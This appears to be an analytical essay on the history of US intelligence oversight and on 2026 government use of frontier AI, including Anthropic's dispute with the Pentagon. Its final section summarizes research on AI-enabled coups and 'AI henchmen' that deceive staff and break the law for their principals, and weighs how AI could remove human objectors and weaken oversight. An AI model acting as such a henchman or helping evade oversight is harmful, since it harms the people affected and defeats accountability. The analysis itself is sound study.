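The congressional leaders who knew about Stellar Wind are harder to judge. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because the secrecy rules kept him from giving the letter to a typist. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", could consult nobody who was, and so could not evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a safe. It is hard to say he looked away. But he and the other leaders could have insisted on briefing the full committees, or held up legislation the White House wanted, and for years they did neither. The White House avoided oversight by the other members by telling only a few leaders, under rules that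 kept them from using the information.

The records conflict on what Bush knew about the interrogation program. The Senate study found no sign in CIA files that any officer had briefed him on the specific techniques before April 2006, by which time the agency had used them on nearly all the prisoners who would undergo them. In his memoir, however, Bush wrote that he had approved them in 2002. If his memory is right, the CIA did not escape the president's oversight. The conclusion that the agency mostly escaped oversight therefore depends on Congress and the Justice Department, which made their decisions based on wrong facts. Roberts's lack of interest, if the CIA recorded it accurately, is the main evidence that the overseers looked away.

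On this record, neither Church nor Pike was right in general. Only the mail opening comes close to fitting Church's image of a rogue elephant. Pike's account of how agencies related to presidents fits more cases, but it leaves out how often officials then deceived everyone else. Both men also underrated the overseers' part, though the Church Committee as a whole did not. It concluded that so much deceit would have been impossible if senior officials and Congress had insisted on reports and prior approval, and it held presidents responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

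### What turns on the answer

If agencies mostly escape oversight, overseers need the power to read an agency's own records and a credible penalty for lying. The committees learned less about the interrogations from four years of oral briefings than from the cables. A duty to report is less useful, because the agency decides what to include. The CIA even helped write that duty. A draft of the 1976 resolution creating the Senate committee required the director to keep it informed of "all" intelligence activities. Agency officials objected that this "would commit us to a lie", since no director could know of them all, and Senate staff struck out the word. The Cipher Brief's *How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA* recounts this approvingly. The objection was reasonable, but the change left more to the agency's judgment about what the committee would want to hear.

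Officials have lied more often than they have been punished. Prosecutors convicted several officials over Iran-Contra, but President George H. W. Bush pardoned some of them, and nobody was charged for destroying the CIA's interrogation tapes.

Neither remedy would have helped with Stennis or Rooney. If overseers mostly acquiesce, reform has to give legislators a reason to look, for instance by giving committee members their own expert staff, longer terms and some public credit for what they find. Telling more members would also help, since if forty people know about a program, it is more likely that one of them will object. It would also increase the risk of leaks, which is the executive branch's usual reason for telling only a few.

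The wrong remedy can make things worse. An agency that briefs an incurious chairman gains a defense, because it can later say that Congress knew.

When a president directs the abuse, checks inside the executive branch are not enough, because he can dismiss the inspectors general, the attorney general and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Threatened resignations changed Stellar Wind in 2004, but they would not have done so under a president who was willing to lose his lawyers. Courts and legislators, whom he cannot fire, therefore have to provide the check, and they need a way to learn the facts that does not depend on him.

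## What exposed the secret programs, and did the reforms hold?

Many members of Congress learned about the secret programs from the newspapers, at the same time as the public. The table gives the time between start and exposure for eight programs. The start is the year officials began the practice, even if it had no code name yet. Exposure is the first published account that documents or officials soon confirmed. The August 1985 New York Times story about Oliver North does not count because Robert McFarlane denied it.

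| Program | Start | Exposure | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Press, then congressional inquiries |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1975 | 22 | Formal overseer (Rockefeller Commission) |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Theft |
| NSA watch list (MINARET) | 1967 | 1975 | 8 | Formal overseer (Church Committee) |
| CHAOS | 1967 | 1974 | 7 | Press |
| Iran-Contra | 1984 | 1986 | 2 | Press (a Lebanese magazine) |
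| Stellar Wind | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Leak to the press |
| Bulk telephone records | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | Leak to the press |

The intervals are 2, 4, 7, 7, 8, 15, 22 and 30 years, and the median is seven and a half years.

Some of the dates are debatable. The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in October 2001 on the president's authority, but the table counts from the first court order in 2006. Starting in 2001 would raise that interval to 12 years and the median to 10. The table counts the watch list from General Yarborough's request in 1967, and starting with its 1969 charter would lower the median to 7. The table dates the exposure of the mail opening to the Rockefeller Commission's report, and using Seymour Hersh's story of December 1974 instead would leave the median unchanged.

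No standing oversight body was the first to expose any of the eight programs. The Rockefeller Commission and the Church Committee were temporary, and both existed because of Hersh's story. Justice Department lawyers acted early on two programs, the watch list in 1973 and Stellar Wind, which Jack Goldsmith challenged in 2004. Each time they got the program stopped or changed, but the public did not learn of it. Litigation exposed none of the eight, though Carl Stern's lawsuit forced the release of more COINTELPRO papers.

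This measure alone would be an unfair test of the intelligence committees and the FISA court, because they are designed to work in secret. Their job is to stop abuses, whether or not the public hears about it.

### What eight cases cannot show

The table can include only exposed programs, so its median is probably too low. If the agencies had also begun four programs in 2009 that are still secret, each would have lasted 17 years so far, and adding them would raise the median to at least 16. Outsiders cannot tell how many such programs exist, if any.

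The record also leaves out some successes of oversight. If a lawyer or a committee quietly stops a plan, there is no scandal and nothing for historians to count. Scholars have debated this problem for the Office of Legal Counsel. *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (Mortenson 2014) notes that the law professor Trevor Morrison thought the office had blocked presidents more often than the known cases show. Ackerman (2011) replied that the selection of opinions that become public might be biased the other way.

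The eight cases in the table cannot establish that secrets now come out sooner. The median time to exposure was 15 years for the five programs that began before the reforms of the 1970s and 4 years for the three that began afterward. But the table includes only programs that have been exposed, and one that began in 2006 and stayed hidden for as long as SHAMROCK did would not enter it until 2036. The cases are also not independent, since four of the eight came out within a year of one another after a single newspaper story.

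### Ending a program, changing the law and punishing people

Four of the programs (SHAMROCK, the mail opening, CHAOS and the watch list) had ended before the public knew of them. Fear of exposure helped end at least one of them, SHAMROCK.

Exposure ended Iran-Contra and COINTELPRO, which the FBI closed seven weeks after the burglary. But much of the surveillance that Bush had authorized under Stellar Wind continued under new legal authority after it was exposed. The telephone program was the only one that ended because Congress banned it.

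Congress took two or three years to change the law after each scandal, and the changes did not always restrict the agencies. It passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. In 1989 it gave the CIA an independent inspector general because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it thought the agency had not been willing enough to police itself before Iran-Contra. In 2008, after Stellar Wind, it gave the president broad surveillance powers, including those in Section 702, and added new internal checks.

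Of these eight programs, only Iran-Contra led to convictions of the officials involved. The Obama administration, however, prosecuted leakers more aggressively than its predecessors had. Mortenson sees those prosecutions as evidence of how effective the leaks were.

### The reforms of 1976–80

Before Congress created permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977, the Armed Services subcommittees that were supposed to watch the CIA trusted it to regulate itself. In January 1978, President Carter ordered the agencies to keep the new committees fully informed. Congress made that duty law in 1980 and also required the agencies to report illegal activities and serious failures, according to the Congressional Research Service.

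The surveillance act of 1978 created the FISA court and introduced *minimization procedures*, which limit how much information about Americans the agencies may collect, keep and pass on. Executive orders set rules on matters outside the act, such as the assassination of foreign leaders and the CIA's use of journalists and clergy.

According to *A Cult of Rules* (Schlanger, 2014), the Church Committee wanted lawyers, above all the attorney general, to enforce such rules. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who was the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights officer in 2010 and 2011, recounts that this part of the reforms nearly failed in 1981. When Richard Willard joined the Justice Department early in the Reagan administration, he found career intelligence officials drafting an order that would have nearly eliminated the attorney general's oversight. Willard persuaded the administration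 to keep that oversight, and the resulting Executive Order 12333 still governs most surveillance outside the act.

The new rules did not stop Reagan's staff from hiding Iran-Contra from the committees. They did better at protecting Americans from domestic spying. In a podcast conversation, Michael Feinberg, a former FBI agent, suggested that the agencies had respected civil liberties fairly well from 1978 until September 10, 2001. Matthew Guariglia, a historian, objected that there had still been infiltration of environmental, anti-apartheid and anti-globalization groups, but he agreed that the violations were less extreme than before 1975 or after 2001. He thought the larger problem was that the government had already built much of the surveillance system it expanded after the September 11 attacks.

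In 2004, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." The commission was mainly worried that weak oversight left Americans less safe, though critics often quote the word as if it were about abuses. The Senate responded by creating an oversight subcommittee within its intelligence committee and ending the committee's eight-year limit on membership.

### Goldsmith's case for the reforms

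In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) makes the best argument that the reforms worked. He accepts that presidents after 2001 claimed enormous powers, but argues that they were also more accountable than any before them. After the hearings of the 1970s, the agencies accepted what he calls a "Grand Bargain" with Congress. It set legal limits, required the president to approve covert action personally, and required regular reports to the congressional committees. Iran-Contra then led the executive branch to take these duties seriously. According to Mortenson's summary of Goldsmith's account, more than a hundred officials, including ten or more lawyers, now typically review a covert action in advance. Inspectors general can read an agency's records, issue subpoenas and refer crimes to the Justice Department.

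The checks also reinforce one another. A reporter reveals a secret, an advocacy group sues, a judge orders the government to answer, and Congress holds hearings on what comes out. This pattern is a counterargument to the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who argued in 2011 that law hardly constrains a president and that having many overseers lets each one leave the work to the others.

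In a lecture on the book, Goldsmith gave an example from late 2005. Congress had just passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which restricted interrogation. The CIA told the White House that it considered its interrogation program illegal under the new law and would not continue it. Bush read the law differently and could have insisted on his reading, because a president's legal interpretation binds the rest of the executive branch, as Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains. But the agency got its way, which is hard to imagine happening in 1965. The check came late, though, because the CIA had already used its harsh techniques on most of the prisoners who would undergo them.

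The Supreme Court also ruled against Bush on the rights of detainees in 2004, 2006 and 2008. According to Mortenson, by 2013 prisoners at Guantánamo Bay had won more than half of the cases that followed the 2008 ruling, and the government had released over 80 percent of those who won.

These examples concern detention and interrogation, where the prisoner knew what the government was doing to him and a lawyer could represent him. People under secret surveillance normally don't know about it and have no lawyer to challenge it. Goldsmith's argument is therefore weaker for surveillance, where Congress responded to Stellar Wind by authorizing more than it forbade. The checks he describes also depend on a leak or a news story to start them, and reporters have sometimes taken years to get one.

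Goldsmith also sets a modest standard of accountability. Azmy (2012), in *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, accuses him of "defining accountability down" and points out that senior officials went unpunished for torture and secret transfers of prisoners. An audience member at Goldsmith's lecture similarly complained that nobody had faced legal consequences. Goldsmith can fairly answer that changing a policy matters more than jailing the officials responsible for it. But an official who expects no penalty has less reason to refuse the next unlawful order.

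Reforms can also weaken with time. Mortenson, who mostly sides with Goldsmith, describes a familiar cycle in which Congress restrains the president after a scandal, then fails to enforce the restraint once public attention moves on. His example is the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which had much less effect when Clinton bombed Kosovo and Obama intervened in Libya. In January 2025, President Trump fired seventeen inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required thirty days' notice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was It Legal for Trump to Fire Seventeen Inspectors General Without Notice?* (2025). In April 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act of 1978 unconstitutional, as Executive Functions reported. That law requires presidents to keep the kind of papers that investigators of past scandals relied on heavily.

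### Schlanger's objection

Schlanger accepts much of Goldsmith's description. A reviewer for Jotwell summarized her view of the NSA as "not a rogue enterprise" but an agency deeply committed to legal compliance. In her article *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014), she calls this system of binding rules, limited court enforcement and powerful lawyers "intelligence legalism" and considers it a useful corrective to the lawlessness before the reforms. She objects that officials ask "Can we (legally) do X?" without also asking whether they should.

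Suppose the NSA's lawyers conclude that the agency may lawfully keep a kind of record for five years. The compliance staff will check that analysts delete the records on time, but it may be nobody's job to ask whether the agency could catch nearly as many terrorists, and expose far fewer innocent people, by keeping them for only two.

She gives several reasons for this gap in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*. First, the law does not require officials to weigh privacy against security. The surveillance act requires the NSA to limit what it keeps about Americans only as far as the government's need for foreign intelligence allows, so any such need can outweigh privacy. Second, compliance takes up nearly all the available attention. Of more than a dozen offices working on compliance or civil liberties at the NSA and among its overseers, she found only two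 with a role in making policy. Finally, lawyers are trained to care about legality, which is different from caring about liberty.

Schlanger also argues that court approval makes political change harder. When the government can say that judges have approved a program, many people assume it is a good idea. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board declined to call Section 702 illegal, and its report on the program then attracted little interest.

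Goldsmith has noticed the same effect. According to Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, he wrote that pushback from Congress and the courts "essentially blessed" Bush's revised policies and made them hard for Obama to resist. He also wrote that, in the Bush administration, the question of what it should do "often collapsed" into what it could lawfully do. Goldsmith and Schlanger therefore agree on much of how this happens. But he thinks a policy that has survived several rounds of challenge has earned its legitimacy, while she thinks the challenges tested only whether it was legal.

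Schlanger makes the stronger case on surveillance. The FISA court's judges approved the telephone program for seven years before the oversight board found that it had hardly helped against terrorism. The judges were asked to interpret the word "relevant," which gave them no particular reason to check whether the program worked. But Schlanger was too pessimistic about politics. In November 2014 she treated a new law protecting Americans from surveillance as hypothetical, and Congress passed one seven months later. A recent court ruling that the program was illegal had helped bring about that law, so legal argument does not always crowd out reform.

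A reply to Schlanger in Just Security asked whether intelligence officials really treat the rules as a moral code or use them as a smokescreen. There is evidence for both. Government lawyers reported the NSA's violations to the FISA court when they could have kept quiet, but the NSA had also misdescribed its programs to the court for years.

### What became rarer and what continued

Since the reforms, campaigns to ruin Americans for their politics seem to have become much rarer. No investigation has found a later federal program on the scale of COINTELPRO, or one like the CIA's twenty years of opening Americans' mail without legal authority. Some of this work may have moved to local police, who Guariglia says in the podcast have often taken over the disruption of political movements. The congressional intelligence committees do not supervise local police.

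Mass collection continued with the approval of courts and Congress. Schlanger, in Democracy Journal, calls the NSA programs exposed in the 1970s "remarkably similar" to the mass surveillance after 2001. The telephone program, like SHAMROCK, took everyone's records from private companies. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data pick out Americans by name, as the watch list did. The later programs are less dangerous in one respect, because agents must follow written rules and auditors check at least some of their searches. The government can also get a great deal of information without any surveillance order. Feinberg said that as an FBI agent he could learn far more about a person from a commercial database than agents forty years earlier could have learned in a year of investigation.

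Officials also kept misleading their overseers, although no reform had made this legal. McFarlane misled them five years after the 1980 law passed, and the CIA misled them about its interrogations more than twenty years after it passed.

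## How close are the intelligence agencies to frontier AI?

By late 2026, US intelligence agencies were using AI models from private companies. The NSA's director had the power to decide which new models counted as unusually good at hacking, and the Director of National Intelligence led a White House task force on AI policy. That year's presidential orders, the court papers from a dispute over military AI and press accounts of the NSA's plans describe agencies that buy, adapt or test companies' models, but none describes an agency building AGI.

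### Permission to build

The president has allowed the intelligence agencies to build their own AI. In June 2026, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. It tells them to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but lets them "develop AI technologies internally" if security or the nature of a mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It sets no limit on how capable these internal systems may be. It also orders a plan for high-security computing centers that could run the next generation of AI, provided Congress supplies the money.

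Other parts of the directive suggest that the agencies were behind the companies. It tells the agencies to speed up their purchases to close "the capability gap" between the AI that the public can use and the AI that national security staff can use. An agency with a secret system better than the companies' would have less reason to do this. But a tightly restricted project might be unknown even to the officials who drafted the directive, and the NSA hid SHAMROCK from the public for thirty years. The directive also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and outsiders do not know what the annex covers.

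The directive forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called such assurances "lip service". That is harsh but has some basis, because the ban covers only surveillance that is unauthorized or already illegal. For years, it would not have applied to the bulk collection of telephone records, because a court had approved the program.

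### Early access to new models

Three days before the directive, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gives the NSA a formal role in testing companies' most advanced models. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting several White House and security officials.

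The order also set up a voluntary arrangement for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two can choose together. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

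Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the order requires the agency to run its classified tests whether or not they take part. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the order does not let the NSA force a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the agency does not decide who may have frontier AI.

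The secrecy of the tests could still cause trouble. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer has little chance of contesting a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. This matters only modestly for now because the order attaches no penalty to being covered, but it would matter much more if Congress or a later president attached duties to the designation.

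The White House had finalized the voluntary framework by August 4, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working out secret safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers complained its AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted "access to all the models". The fullest account of his remarks is ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He said the NSA was talking to the companies with the most advanced systems. He did not name them, confirm that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the voluntary program was fully running. He promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied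 with the law.

The NSA wants AI partly as ordinary software for its staff. In September its cybersecurity chief said AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). The agency could use a model on the developer's computers or run a copy inside a government system. The choice affects oversight because a developer can monitor requests that reach its own computers but may not see any activity on the government's.

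### The civilian testers

The Commerce Department tests models too, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office. The center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safety limits, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

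In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the center has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies it tests. The June order makes the Commerce Department one of several bodies to consult on the new framework, but not one of those the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models.

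### Anthropic's two restrictions

A lawsuit by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put much of the government's use of frontier AI on the public record. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that are mostly undisputed. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person making the decision.

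These prohibitions existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told the company.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake there could be grave. On surveillance, it said that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

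Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Thayer, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, later made the Pentagon's case more fully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

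It is reasonable to want officials who answer to voters, rather than a company, to decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But a limit to lawful uses is weaker than it sounds when the government can interpret the law in secret. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" in 2006 could have had to help with the telephone program until an appeals court ruled against the program in 2015.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", which lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei answered on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced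 the supply-chain risk designation that day and formally made it on March 3, under two laws.

Unlike the telegraph companies in 1945, Anthropic refused publicly and went to court. But its refusal did little to limit the Pentagon. Reuters reports that about two months later, the Pentagon had agreements with seven other AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

### Two laws and two rulings

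Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining reason was that it did not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

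Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Hegseth had exceeded the statute. She also thought the government had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and right afterward the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin had applied a law about the danger that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the appeals court applied one that refers to "any person". The majority held that the second law does not require bad intent. It also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because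 of the company's public advocacy.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin's order makes the first point look weak, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second conflicts with Amodei's public statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

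Both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with the government's aims, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026). This would weaken suppliers' restrictions, which are one of the few checks on an agency's use of AI that do not depend on an official overseer.

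Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and justified it later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive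 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Meanwhile the June directive had turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two of the president's advisers.

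### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet some of its staff reportedly used a new Anthropic model after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports, citing an unnamed official, that NSA "red teams", which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had used Mythos through this program.

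In mid-2026 the administration then put export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to pull back the release of Mythos 5, its newest version. Two unnamed people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. One said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. If these accounts are right, the NSA was a customer affected by a White House decision and did not control the technology.

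Even a member of Congress entitled to classified information may struggle to find out how the NSA uses a model like Mythos. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks. Both accounts may be true, since a red team could have broken into nearly every system during the test. The public cannot tell, because the results are secret and the official spoke anonymously.

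### The Super Intelligence Force

The intelligence community's most visible role in AI is now policymaking. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. The name means roughly "AI task force", because five days earlier Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. In the announcement, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes, Trump gave the force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" on AI, but did not direct it to build a model.

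The White House has released few details, so most of what is known about the group's charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

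The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If that period began with the announcement, the report would be due about February 1, 2027. The group's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. It is also due to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

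Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that by October 19 the group was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk as a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the administration had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

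A task force that advises on rules for companies is much less worrying than a secret weapons program, but its leaders have an interest in the rules they would help shape, because their own departments want to use the companies' products. Clayton supervises agencies that want more access to the companies' models. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memorandum that Lin found inadequate.

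## Would advanced AI make an intelligence agency harder to oversee?

Past secret programs ran into practical limits that nobody had designed as safeguards. Agencies could not read everything they collected, and they needed help from many people, some of whom objected or talked to reporters. Advanced AI could weaken both limits and make it harder for overseers to understand what an agency is doing. But AI could also help overseers, for example by reading an agency's files for them. Experiments have demonstrated some of these effects on a small scale, but the largest are still forecasts.

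### The cost of reading

Near the end of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed 150,000 telegrams a month. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. If a telegram has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and a model costs $5 for every million tokens it reads, a month's telegrams would come to 30 million tokens and cost $150 to read, or $1,500 at ten times that price. A person who reads 300 words a minute, the speed given in Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, would need 1,250 hours, which is about a month's work for eight people.

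Having to pay eight salaries would not have stopped the NSA. By then its computers could pick out messages that contained listed words or names, so people had less to read. The saving matters more at the scale of Section 702, under which the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year by 2011. The table uses the same assumptions for telegrams and internet communications, though many emails are longer than a telegram.

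| | SHAMROCK, one month | Section 702, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 150,000 | 250 million |
| Tokens | 30 million | 50 billion |
| Cost for a model to read them | $150 | $250,000 |
| Hours for people to read them | 1,250 | about 2.1 million |
| Full-time readers | 8 | about 1,100 |

If an agency could afford to have AI read every message it collects, it would not have to decide in advance which names or words to look for. An analyst could ask for every message that sounded sympathetic to a planned strike.

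Reading is only one constraint, however. An agency still has to obtain the messages, store them, and run the model on computers cleared for secret material. It also has to deal with the model's mistakes. A model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 250 million messages would produce 2.5 million false reports a year, and the agency would have to pay people to check them or act on them unchecked.

Reason reports that in 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small AI company to map fentanyl distribution networks, and that the company's software identified 400 percent more people engaged in illicit activity than older methods had. That is an improvement only if the additional people were correctly identified, and Reason also warns that such inferences can be inaccurate and hard to challenge.

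### Fewer people to object

The CIA stopped helping the NSA monitor calls about drugs after the CIA's general counsel objected. The NSA had asked for help only because it did not trust its young operators with Americans' names. If software could have monitored the calls, the NSA would not have needed the CIA or the operators.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone who tries today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to him alone. Replacing the technicians, analysts and lawyers whom a surveillance program now needs could similarly remove people who might complain to an inspector general.

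*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that would break the law for the people they serve whenever the expected benefit outweighed the risk of getting those people into trouble. Unlike a human official, an AI system does not have to consider prison or a lawsuit. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging an order to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and had deceived the medical staff in the same way, he might have nobody to sue, because the law allows such suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune.

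The history of the intelligence agencies only partly supports this argument. Most people who worked on the secret programs cooperated for years, and very few officials went to prison. SHAMROCK lasted 30 years even though the telegraph executives had feared at the start that a union would report it.

One person can expose a program, as Snowden did. Suppose that each person who knows of an illegal program has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. With a thousand people involved, the chance that at least one will report it in a year is about 63 percent. If AI cuts the number of people to 20, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

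This loss of human cooperation is still a forecast. As far as the public knows, the agencies use AI to help their analysts and have not replaced them. The NSA's deputy director has promised that people will check the AI's work.

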